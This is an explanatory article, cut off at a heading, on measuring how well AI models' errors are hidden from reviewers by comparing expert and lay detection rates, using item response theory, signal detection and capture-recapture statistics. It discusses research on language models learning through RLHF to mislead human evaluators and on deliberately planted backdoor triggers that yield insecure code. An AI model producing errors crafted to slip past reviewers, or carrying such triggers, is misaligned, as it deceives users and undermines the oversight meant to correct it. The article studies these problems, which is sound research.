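# Using the gap between expert and novice detection rates to measure how hidden model errors are

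## What the expert–novice detection gap is

The expert–novice detection gap is the difference between how often experts and lay readers notice the errors in an AI model's output. If experts notice 90% of a model's errors and lay readers notice 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. An error that experts notice and lay readers miss is in some sense hidden, so the gap might measure how well the model's errors are hidden.

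On the telemedicine site HealthTap, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was given the same question and said the surgery might help, though "this is not guaranteed". *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) prints this answer next to a HealthTap doctor's reply, which begins with "No". Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, usually because a lung has collapsed, and doctors treat it by putting a drainage tube between the ribs. Lung reduction surgery treats pulmonary emphysema, a different disease. A physician can spot that GPT-3 confused the two, but a reader who knows only that emphysema has to do with the lungs has no reason to doubt the answer, and its cautious wording makes it sound more responsible than it is.

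Other errors go unnoticed because they resemble good general advice. If a chatbot told a pancreatic cancer patient who had lost weight to switch to low-fat food, most people would think the advice reasonable. But Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* advises patients who have lost weight to avoid low-fat and "diet" products, because these patients need more calories and protein. A Guardian investigation (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, had given inaccurate health information and put people at risk of harm.

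### From cases to rates

To count such cases, researchers need a *reference label* for each answer, which is a verdict on whether it contains an error. They score everyone else's judgments against this label. A group's *detection rate* is the share of real errors that its members flag, and its *miss rate* is one minus the detection rate. Some papers, including *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), call the miss rate the "false positive rate" because a person has accepted a wrong output as correct. The *false alarm rate* is the share of error-free answers that the group wrongly flags. Researchers should report it alongside the detection rate, because someone who flags every answer will catch every error. The *detection gap* is the expert detection rate minus the novice detection rate on the same errors, in percentage points.

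The novice counts below come from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), which had 115 members of the public judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a feverish child. Ten of the answers were accurate and five were not. Anyone who disagreed with the statement "I think the advice is accurate" counts as having flagged the answer. The survey had no expert group, so the second row uses invented counts for 20 imaginary physicians judging the same 15 exchanges.

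| Group | Judgements of wrong answers | Flagged | Detection rate | Miss rate | Judgements of sound answers | Flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers (survey counts) | 575 | 333 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 1,150 | 156 | 13.6% |
| Physicians (invented) | 100 | 90 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 200 | 10 | 5.0% |

The gap is 90.0 minus 57.9, or 32.1 points, averaged over quite different errors. Lay readers flagged the bad heartburn advice 76.5% of the time, but the bad advice on chest pain and on headaches only 41.7% of the time. If the hypothetical physicians caught each error 90% of the time, the gap would range from 13.5 points for heartburn to 48.3 for chest pain and headaches.

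It also depends on bookkeeping. In 112 of the 575 judgements of wrong answers the participant chose "neutral", and the table treats those as misses. Counting them as flags lifts the lay detection rate to 77.4% and, with the physicians' figure unchanged, cuts the gap to 12.6 points, although nobody has noticed anything new. (The lay false alarm rate goes up too, to 24.8%.)

The gap also depends on what a flag must contain. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's answer about the trial runs of a microphone array. A scientist who knew the project noted that the answer left out the main initial test, and marked it both as incomplete and as wrong about chronology. A model developer marked the same answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information, but didn't mention chronology. If a flag only has to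 indicate that something is wrong with the answer, both people detected the error and there is no gap, but if it must name the error, only the scientist detected the chronological one.

### Who counts as an expert, and who sets the labels

An *expert* is an evaluator with tested or professionally established skill in the subject of the output. A *novice* lacks that skill; "lay" and "non-expert" mean the same thing, and a *crowdworker* is a novice hired online for small tasks. Self-description is a poor substitute for a test. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models decide whether "they" is singular or plural. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, those who did not scored 69.0%, and local students with English-language expertise scored 80.8%. According to the paper, the recruitment platform's wording about "English language"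 expertise probably failed to convey that it meant linguistics. A researcher who relied on the crowdworkers' self-descriptions would have found almost no gap, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the items.

An expert detection rate has to be measured against labels that the experts being tested did not write. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians rate 150 GPT-3 answers for accuracy, and used those ratings to sort the answers into high and low accuracy. Lay readers then called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, along with 95% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives a detection rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Giving the physicians a detection rate of 100%, and so reporting a gap of 87 points, would be circular because their own ratings defined which answers were inaccurate. Independent labels could come from a program's test suite, errors that the researchers planted,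 or other experts with more time, for example.

Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them as significantly less accurate than doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know the source found no significant difference. An answer could also be labelled "low accuracy" because of several ratings of "maybe", which the instructions reserved for information that is debatable or depends on the situation. Some of what the lay readers "missed" may therefore not have been errors. Denecke and Gabarron set their labels by their own judgement and no clinician checked them, so those labels are weaker still.

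*Concealment*, which the gap is meant to measure, is how hard an error is for a specified evaluator to notice with specified time and tools. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), while the reference answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. People who miss an error in three minutes might notice it in an hour, so an error's concealment depends on the evaluator and conditions as well as the error.

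### Why the number would be useful

Developers train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

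Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether people approve of it, and how strongly the reward model predicts that they will. Training increases this predicted approval. If reviewers miss an error, they approve of the answer as much as they would a correct one, the reward model learns this pattern, and training makes similar answers more likely. This process doesn't require malice, and Wen and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether it happens in practice.

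The people who rate model outputs are often not experts in the subject they judge. Wen and colleagues write that much of the feedback companies use to train, rank and advertise models comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on an evaluation. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of studies of machine-written text had used domain experts as evaluators. Experts are slow and expensive, but if a developer could use a small sample of their judgements to measure how many errors cheaper reviewers miss, the developer would know how far to trust the rest of the ratings and where to use the experts' time.

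### Three meanings of "hidden"

An error may be hidden in the sense that it is hard to notice. In the emphysema example, the reader lacks the knowledge needed to notice the mistake, and nothing in the answer suggests that anyone or anything was trying to conceal it.

An error may also be hidden because training favoured it. Reviewers penalise obvious mistakes but miss subtle ones, so after enough rounds the remaining mistakes are disproportionately subtle. Wen and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because the developers didn't ask for it.

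Someone may also have hidden the error on purpose. Wen and colleagues use "I-Sophistry" for misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately induce, for instance by prompting a model to deceive people or training it to write subtly insecure code when a certain trigger appears. The term refers to the researchers' intention. A model that itself aimed to deceive would be a separate case, and identifying it would require evidence about the model's aims.

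A detection rate is evidence only about the first meaning. If 60% of lay readers miss a wrong sentence, they miss it whether it got there by accident, by selection or by design. Showing that training was responsible requires comparing the same model before and after training, and showing purpose requires evidence from something other than the readers. The distinction can also affect whether a detector works. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on the model with the deliberately planted trigger but did little better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading answers came from ordinary RLHF.

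### Noticing, preferring, following and guessing the author

Few studies were designed to measure the detection gap, so most of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers asked people a slightly different question. Four measured outcomes recur across the studies, and only one of them is detection.

To measure detection, researchers have to ask evaluators about errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared answers by ChatGPT and by physicians to 70 real queries about medication. They asked evaluators whether they found any factually wrong information and, separately, which answer was better. To check the blinding, they also recorded whether the evaluators could tell which answers came from the AI. All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers and found wrong facts more often in ChatGPT's. The evaluators had one,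 four and 23 years of professional experience, but comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of expertise, because there was one person at each level and even the "beginner" was a doctor.

Preference is a looser guide, because people weigh errors against everything else they like or dislike in an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 outputs and another group score the same outputs for overall quality. In a regression, refusing to answer lowered the scores most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Because different people marked the errors, we can't tell whether the scorers overlooked the factual errors or saw them and cared little. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an answer is free of factual errors, and a difference between expert and lay preferences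 could come from taste.

Following wrong advice has the most direct consequences of these outcomes, but it also can differ from whether someone notices the error. Someone may doubt an answer and follow it anyway because the suggested step is easy, or believe it and still call a doctor. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers rated their tendency to follow the advice at 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and the differences were not statistically significant. In both this experiment and Denecke and Gabarron's survey, participants imagined themselves as patients and reported what they intended to do.

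Guessing that a text came from an AI has the least to do with detecting errors. A reader can recognise a chatbot's style but miss its mistake, or notice the mistake but attribute it to a doctor. In Shekar and colleagues' study, lay readers identified the source at close to chance rates: 50% of the time for doctors' answers and for low-accuracy AI answers, and 53% for high-accuracy AI answers.

### The question in testable form

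If the detection gap measures how hidden errors are, it should be wider for errors that are harder to notice. One way to test this is to have the same experts and the same novices look for two sets of errors, with the same time and tools. One set would be harder to notice by some independent standard, such as the time a careful reader needs to find the errors.

The prediction could easily fail. Some errors are *hidden from both* groups, meaning that neither experts nor novices flag them. If a model's mistakes moved into that category, the model would become harder to check while its gap shrank. The gap can also change while the errors stay the same. Researchers hope for this in the oversight experiments known as "sandwiching", where non-experts get help in reaching expert-level judgements. The question is therefore whether the gap grows as concealment increases when the evaluators and their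 working conditions are held fixed.

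## How detection rates relate to how well an error is hidden

People who design exams have a simple model of how likely a student is to answer a question correctly, and the same model can describe how likely a reader is to notice an error. It is called the Rasch model, and it is the simplest member of a family known as item response theory. Every reader has a skill, every error has a difficulty, and both are numbers on one scale:

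probability of detection = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In this model, an error's difficulty represents how well it is hidden. A reader whose skill equals that difficulty has a 50% chance of noticing the error.

### The gap rises and then falls

Suppose novices have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 2. The formula gives the following detection rates.

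| Difficulty of the error | Novices | Experts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4.1 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 22.2 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 22.2 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4.1 |

At difficulty −3, nearly everyone notices the error, so experts have almost no room to do better than novices and the gap between them is 4 points. At difficulty 1, the gap reaches 46 points. At difficulty 5, it falls back to 4 points because hardly anyone in either group notices the error. A small gap can therefore mean that an error is obvious or that it is hidden from nearly everyone.

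The gap between expert and novice detection rates is largest when the two rates add up to 100%. The slope of the gap with respect to difficulty is (expert rate − novice rate) × (expert rate + novice rate − 1). As long as experts do better than novices, the gap widens with difficulty while the rates add up to more than 100% and narrows once they add up to less. In the earlier table, the hypothetical physicians detected 90% of errors and the real lay readers detected 57.9%, so slightly better-hidden errors would have widened that gap. If the rates had been 40% and 15%, better-hidden errors would have narrowed it.

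The gap is about 4 percentage points for both the obvious error and the nearly invisible one, but the rates themselves distinguish the two. Novices and experts detect the obvious error 95% and 99% of the time, compared with 0.7% and 4.7% for the nearly invisible one. Researchers can also calculate an error's difficulty from either group's rate by subtracting the natural logarithm of the odds of detection (the detection rate divided by the miss rate) from the group's skill. For example, a novice skill of 0 and detection rate of 26.9% give a difficulty of 0 − (−1) = 1, and an expert skill of 2 and detection rate of 73.1% give 2 − 1 = 1. If the model were exactly right and researchers already knew both skills, they would therefore need only one of the two rates.

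The Rasch model implies that experts have the same advantage on every error, with odds of detection 7.4 times those of novices in our example. Real errors will often violate this assumption. A doctor's advantage is presumably much larger for a confusion between two kinds of emphysema than for an arithmetic slip in the same answer. If novices catch each of these errors 40% of the time, while doctors catch the confusion 95% of the time and the slip 65% of the time, the gaps are 55 and 25 points, even though the two errors are equally well hidden from novices. Exam designers call this pattern differential item functioning, meaning that a question is easier for one group than its overall skill would predict. In such cases, the gap measures how much noticing the error depends on specialist knowledge, which the novice rate alone does not.

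Averaging across errors can make even a pair of rates misleading. If half of a model's errors have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 5, novices detect 48% overall and experts 52%. Half of these errors are obvious and the rest almost invisible, but a reader who saw only the averages could conclude that the model makes a lot of moderately hard errors for which expertise barely helps. Researchers therefore need to report the two rates for each error, or at least for groups of similar errors.

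### False alarms and the readiness to flag

In the Rasch model, a flag counts as proof that the reader noticed the error, but a reader may also flag an answer because they flag a lot of answers. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to notice errors from the tendency to flag. It assumes that every answer raises some amount of suspicion in the reader. Suspicion follows a bell curve for both sound and faulty answers, with the same spread but a higher average for faulty ones. The reader flags an answer when their suspicion passes a personal threshold.

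*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the bell curve. *Response bias* is where the reader puts the threshold. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose novices detect 40% of errors with a 10% false alarm rate, and experts detect 70% with a 30% false alarm rate. The detection gap is 30 points. The novices' d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03, and the experts' is 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05. By this measure the two groups are almost equally good at telling faulty answers from sound ones, but the experts flag answers more readily. If the novices lowered their threshold until they also flagged 30% of sound answers, they would detect 69% of the errors, and the gap would shrink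 to about 1 point.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example of how much the threshold can affect detection rates. It models an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker, and calculates how many errors the staff would catch if the checker failed. In one simulated case, they catch 50.0% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate. If they accept a 20% false alarm rate, they catch 78.9% with no increase in skill.

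Sensitivity (d′) is also less affected than the detection rate by how "neutral" responses are counted in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. Counting them as flags raises false alarms as well as detections, so d′ changes only from 1.30 to 1.43.

None of this works without error-free items in the test, because a researcher who shows people only faulty answers has no false alarm rate. Nor can the researcher skip the labels and compare how often each group flags ordinary output. If 20% of answers are faulty, the novices in the example would flag 16% of all answers and the experts 38%, and most of the experts' flags would be false alarms. *SALUS* (2026), which presents an automated auditor for collections of database-query problems, corrects for this with a standard formula:

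share flagged = detection rate × share faulty + false alarm rate × share sound

The auditor's detection and false alarm rates came from 200 hand-labelled problems per collection. Solving the formula for the share of problems with annotation errors gave an estimate of about 37% for one widely used collection, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%.

The finding that the two groups are equally sensitive depends on the bell curves. In a different model, a reader either notices an error or guesses, and guesses "faulty" as often as they flag sound answers. The share of errors noticed is then (detection rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate), which is 33% for the novices and 57% for the experts, so the same four numbers imply a real gap of 24 points. Asking readers to point to the error helps show whether this gap is real, because a lucky guess will rarely land on the right sentence. Researchers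 can also collect graded confidence ratings to check whether the bell curves fit, and Gan and Gan recommend another version of the index if the two curves have different spreads.

### Estimating the errors that nobody finds

A detection rate is the fraction of real errors that reviewers find, but nobody knows how many errors fresh model output contains. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. In the simplest version of capture–recapture, which Pollock (1981) reviews in *Capture-Recapture Models*, they catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a new sample. If a large share of the new sample is marked, the first catch must have included a large share of the population.

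Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied the idea to two people reading the same proofs independently. If the proofs contain an unknown number M of misprints, and the readers notice any given one with probabilities p and q, they should find about Mp and Mq, with about Mpq on both lists. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives an estimate of M. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) notes that Polya's argument lacked a rigorous theorem and supplies one.

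Suppose the readers are a group of experts who find 60 errors and a group of novices who find 30, with 24 errors on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 30 / 24 = 75. Together the groups found 60 + 30 − 24 = 66 errors, so an estimated 9 were missed by both. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives a formula for this remainder, which is the number of errors only the experts found times the number only the novices found, divided by the overlap. Here that is 36 × 6 / 24 = 9.

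The figure of 9 is very imprecise even if every assumption holds. A variance formula in Pollock's review gives the estimated total a standard error of about 5, so the data are compatible with anywhere from zero to nearly 20 hidden errors.

Software engineers took up the method in the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to Mills and Basin. In 1972 Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and measuring what share of them the testers found. A year later Basin compared what two testers found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in software inspections, in which several people read the same document looking for faults, to 1992.

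#### Why the estimate is usually too low

Polya's argument depends on every error being equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that, of 100 errors, 50 are easy to notice and 50 are hard. Experts notice 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, while novices notice 50% and 10%. On average, the experts find 45 + 15 = 60 errors, the novices find 25 + 5 = 30, and both find 22.5 + 1.5 = 24. These are the same counts as in the example above, so the formula again gives a total of 75, although there are 100 errors. It therefore estimates 9 hidden errors instead of 34.

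The formula underestimates the total number of errors because the overlap consists mostly of easy ones. Experts found 60% of all errors but 80% of the novices' errors (24 of 30), because the novices' list is full of errors that anyone would find. The formula uses 80% as the experts' detection rate for all errors. In general, the overlap grows whenever errors that are hard for one group are also hard for the other, and a larger overlap produces a smaller estimate.

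*The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) proves that whenever some misprints are harder to see than others, more survive repeated readings than a model that treats them all alike predicts. For example, "adn" and "hte" are much easier to see than a misspelling in the title of a German mathematics journal. Suppose readers catch 75% of misprints on average. If all misprints are equally hard to see, 6.25% survive two readings. If readers always catch half of the misprints and catch the other half only 50% of the time, 12.5% survive.

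The bias appears in populations of known size. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, discusses an experiment in which researchers trapped rabbits on 18 nights in an enclosure that held 135. A standard estimator that assumes equal catchability gave 96. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA who had read requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared the estimates with the true number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four readers, no method met their standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme overestimates. With three readers, their preferred method typically gave an estimate 27% too low.

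Dependence between readers adds to the problem. Experts and novices who consult the same website or AI assistant will tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar dependence in medicine, where hospital doctors often supply the diagnoses in hospital records and also notify the disease registers, so cases missing from one list are likely to be missing from the other. Checking for dependence between two lists requires a third, and the review found only one study that had used three.

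#### Partial remedies, and a bias in the other direction

Tierney suggests sorting errors into categories within which they are about equally hard to find. In the example, this gives the correct total of 100 on average, with 45 × 25 / 22.5 = 50 easy errors and 15 × 5 / 1.5 = 50 hard ones. In practice, the overlap in the hard category would be only one or two errors, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly. Someone would also have to sort the errors without knowing how often people miss them.

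Chao's remedy is to take many samples and count the animals caught only once or twice. A large number caught exactly once suggests that many others were never caught. The estimate of the number never caught is the square of the number caught once, divided by twice the number caught twice. The traps caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice, which gives about 58 unseen and a total of 134, almost exactly right. However, Chao derives the formula as a lower bound and recommends at least five samples. Its estimates also varied widely, from 253 to 691, across 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxis. To use the formula on model errors, a researcher would record each evaluator's finds separately instead of merging them into two group lists.

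Capture–recapture methods use the cases people caught to estimate how often they catch the elusive ones. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, makes this point about the classical corrections. Pollock warns that some animals may be "essentially invisible" and that no model can deal with them. Likewise, if nobody in either group knows enough to recognise an error, researchers can learn about it only from a source other than the evaluators.

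False alarms push the estimate up. Suppose the novices' list had 36 entries because 6 of them were not errors. The two lists would still share 24 entries, so the estimated total would rise from 75 to 60 × 36 / 24 = 90, and the estimated number of errors that both groups missed would double from 9 to 18. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, show that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate is exactly the true total divided by the share of correct entries on the other list. They were counting how parts of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis depend on one another, and a text search whose matches were 81.8% correct gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number. The estimate also rises if two people find the same error but describe it so differently that the researcher counts it twice. Briand and colleagues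 had two people merge the defect lists for this reason.

Undiscovered errors affect the detection gap because the gap is the difference between the number of errors experts and novices find, divided by the total number of errors. In the running example, experts find 30 more errors than novices. The gap is 45 points if researchers count only the 66 errors that somebody found, 40 points with the estimated total of 75, and 30 points with the true total of 100. Researchers who take their reference labels only from the errors evaluators found will therefore overstate the gap.

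### Other ways to summarise the two rates

Several other summaries are available, and some track how well an error is hidden more closely than the gap does. The table below gives their values for three of the errors from the Rasch model.

| Measure | Obvious (−3) | Middling (1) | Nearly invisible (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection gap | 4.1 points | 46.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Expert detection rate ÷ novice detection rate | 1.04 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
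| Novice miss rate ÷ expert miss rate | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.04 |
| Novice miss rate | 4.7% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Expert miss rate | 0.7% | 26.9% | 95.3% |

The ratio of detection rates has an advantage over the gap because it rises with difficulty throughout, but it becomes very unstable for well-hidden errors. At a novice detection rate of 0.7%, 200 novice judgments yield one or two flags, and the ratio doubles if there is one flag instead of two. A researcher who divides miss rates instead will see the ratio fall as errors get harder, and could draw the opposite conclusion from the same data.

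The expert and novice miss rates are the most direct measures of how well errors are hidden from each group. The expert miss rate is especially useful because it keeps rising even as the gap shrinks. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to know about the errors that experts missed.

Researchers could instead measure how long people take to notice an error. This avoids a problem with the gap, which can rise and fall for a single error as the time limit changes. Take the middling error, and assume that the rates of 27% and 73% came from a three-minute test in which each group had a constant chance per minute of noticing it. The gap would have been 15 points with a limit of half a minute, 34 with ten minutes, and 4 with thirty minutes. The median times, 6.6 minutes for novices and 1.6 for experts, stay the same whatever the limit. The assumption of a constant chance is optimistic,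 though, because someone who has never heard of subcutaneous emphysema may stare at the answer for an hour without getting any closer to finding the error. Researchers also have to include the people who never find the error, for example by reporting the share still unsuccessful at each minute, because averaging only the successful readers' times would make a well-hidden error look easy to find.

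Researchers can estimate each error's difficulty from both groups' data at once by fitting the Rasch model, or a more flexible version of it, to many evaluators' judgments of many errors. By construction, the estimate is higher for better-hidden errors. But the model only determines differences between skill and difficulty, so a fall in detection could mean that the errors are harder or that the evaluators are less skilled, as may happen over time when people rely on automated checks. To tell which, researchers have to include some of the same errors in every round of testing or retest the evaluators separately. Without further assumptions, the model gives no finite estimate for an error that everyone or no one detects.

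Gan and Gan measure what expertise adds by subtracting the squared d′ of people without the relevant training from the squared d′ of trained people working without the automated checker. They square d′ because, in their model, independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. Trained staff who catch 50% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate have a d′ of 1.645, and untrained people have a d′ of 0.5, so the difference between the squares is 2.46. The difference is only 0.04 for the experts and novices in the signal detection example, even though their detection rates differed by 30 percentage points.

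This corrects for readiness to flag, but it still does not measure concealment. The same model multiplies everyone's d′ by the strength of the trace the error leaves. If the trace becomes half as strong, d′ falls to about 0.82 for trained people and 0.25 for untrained people, and the difference between their squares drops from 2.46 to 0.61. At the same false alarm rate, trained people now catch 21% of errors and untrained people 8%. The measure has fallen by three quarters even though the errors are better hidden from both groups.

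### What a sound test would look like

Gan and Gan propose a protocol, not yet validated, for testing whether people can still catch errors without an automated checker. Much of it also applies to comparing experts with novices. An organisation using the protocol specifies which class of errors people must catch, when they must catch it and what information they will have. It then tests them on cases they have not seen before, with independent judges deciding which cases contain errors, and records false alarms as well as misses. If natural errors are too rare, it plants known errors in work that someone has otherwise verified. For AI-generated research, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or a leak of test data into the training data.

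Measuring the detection gap requires experts and novices to judge the same items. If experts judge specialist answers and novices judge everyday ones, the difference between their detection rates will partly reflect the difference between the answers. Both groups also need the same time, access to search engines and other tools, and information about how many errors to expect, because someone who has been told that half of the answers are wrong will flag more of them. A convenient design is to prepare a faulty and a corrected version of each answer and show each evaluator only one, so that the error-free items match the faulty ones in topic, length and style.

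Evaluators should mark where the error is and say what is wrong, because only flagging that an error exists would have hidden the gap in the microphone array example. Marking the location also helps distinguish noticing an error from guessing, which is useful because the two models of false alarms give different estimates of how much evaluators guess.

The reference labels have to come from outside both groups, and planting errors is not quite enough to guarantee this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 documents with five planted errors each, and counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified a defect already in the document. In a comparison of people, this rule would penalise experts more than novices, because experts are more likely to find defects that weren't planted. Someone should therefore verify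 the supposedly clean material before the test, and independent judges should review unexpected findings afterwards.

Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that defects planted in software are much easier to find than natural ones. Gan and Gan note that a test with planted errors measures detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The gap between expert and novice detection rates rises and then falls as errors become better hidden, so a gap measured on planted errors may be at a different point on that curve from the gap for a model's own mistakes.

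### How many judgments are enough

Suppose experts and novices each make 200 independent judgments of faulty items, and experts detect 70% of the errors while novices detect 40%. The gap is 30 points, and its standard error is the square root of (0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 4.7 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 690 judgments per group.

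Judgments in real studies are seldom independent. If ten evaluators judge 20 errors each, careful evaluators will do better across their 20 than careless ones. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The 200 judgments are then worth about 69 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 9 points to 16.

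Judgments also cluster by error. If 200 experts and 200 novices all judge one error, the researcher learns a lot about that error but almost nothing about the model's other mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts and tested whether AI reviewers caught them. It treated the judgments of each error as one cluster, with 145 clusters in all. A study of the detection gap should allow for clustering by both person and error, which in practice means recruiting more people and using more errors instead of collecting more judgments from the same people on the same errors.

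Estimating sensitivity also takes a large sample. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ when people catch half of the errors with a 5% false alarm rate. Using 400 clean cases lowers it to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases. Comparing two groups combines the uncertainty in both estimates. In the example where novices scored 1.03 and experts 1.05, 100 faulty and 100 clean judgments per group would give the difference a 95% margin of error of about 0.55, which is too wide to establish that the groups were equally sensitive.

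Testing whether the gap widens as errors become harder to notice is even more demanding, because it means comparing two gaps. With 200 independent judgments per group for each of two sets of errors, and detection rates near 70% and 40%, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 13 points, so a change of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Researchers would do better to choose sets that differ widely in difficulty. They would also do better to use at least three, since two sets on opposite sides of the difficulty level where the gap peaks could have the same gap.

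## Studies in which experts and lay annotators judge the same outputs

In 2023, Hosking and two colleagues tested whether human ratings are a sound basis for evaluating and training models. They checked chatbot answers for errors and compared their findings with those of crowdworkers. The two groups differed most when the answers sounded confident. They did not set out to measure how hidden the errors were, but their experiment is the closest precedent for doing so with an expert–novice gap.

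### Confident answers and factual errors

The researchers collected 1,500 outputs from five language models, which summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. They varied the style with hidden instructions, including one to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". When they asked one model how to make sloe gin, the cautious version said it knew little about the drink and described ordinary gin instead, while the assertive version began with "Sure!" and immediately gave a recipe.

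Crowdworkers, who could not see the instructions, marked whether each output contained a factual error. Their guidelines were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers labelled a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
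|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 | 11 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 | 4.2 |

(The differences come from unrounded rates, so some are 0.1 off.)

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer, so the difference between the two groups grew from 5.4 points to 22.3. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the hesitant answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not widen the difference, although Hosking and colleagues had expected it to make answers more believable.

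These are flagging rates, so they include any false alarms. If the researchers' figures are the true error rates, the crowdworkers detected at most 57% of the errors in hesitant answers (7.1 divided by 12.5), 21% in baseline answers and 9% in assertive ones. These maximums assume that every flag was correct, which is unlikely. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers marked answers as factually wrong more often when the model had written them for a different request, although that doesn't make an answer false. They may similarly have flagged hesitant answers because they disliked the tone.

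The expert sample was also small. The researchers' percentages match counts of 6 errors in 48 hesitant answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few answers, a change in the gap between experts and crowdworkers has a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap grew by 16.9 points from hesitant to assertive answers, which only just exceeds that margin, and by 6.2 points from baseline to assertive answers, which is well within it. The fall in the crowdworkers' own rate, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is more certain because they judged all 1,500 outputs.

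The "experts" here were language-technology researchers who knew the hypothesis, and nothing suggests that they knew more than the crowdworkers about gin or consumer products. Their advantage probably came from taking more care. They also found more repetition, which anyone can see by reading attentively. They marked 10.5% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the crowdworkers marked 1.2%. So at least part of the difference reflects effort or a stricter idea of what counts as an error, and would exist even if both groups had the same knowledge.

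### Professional translators and everyone else

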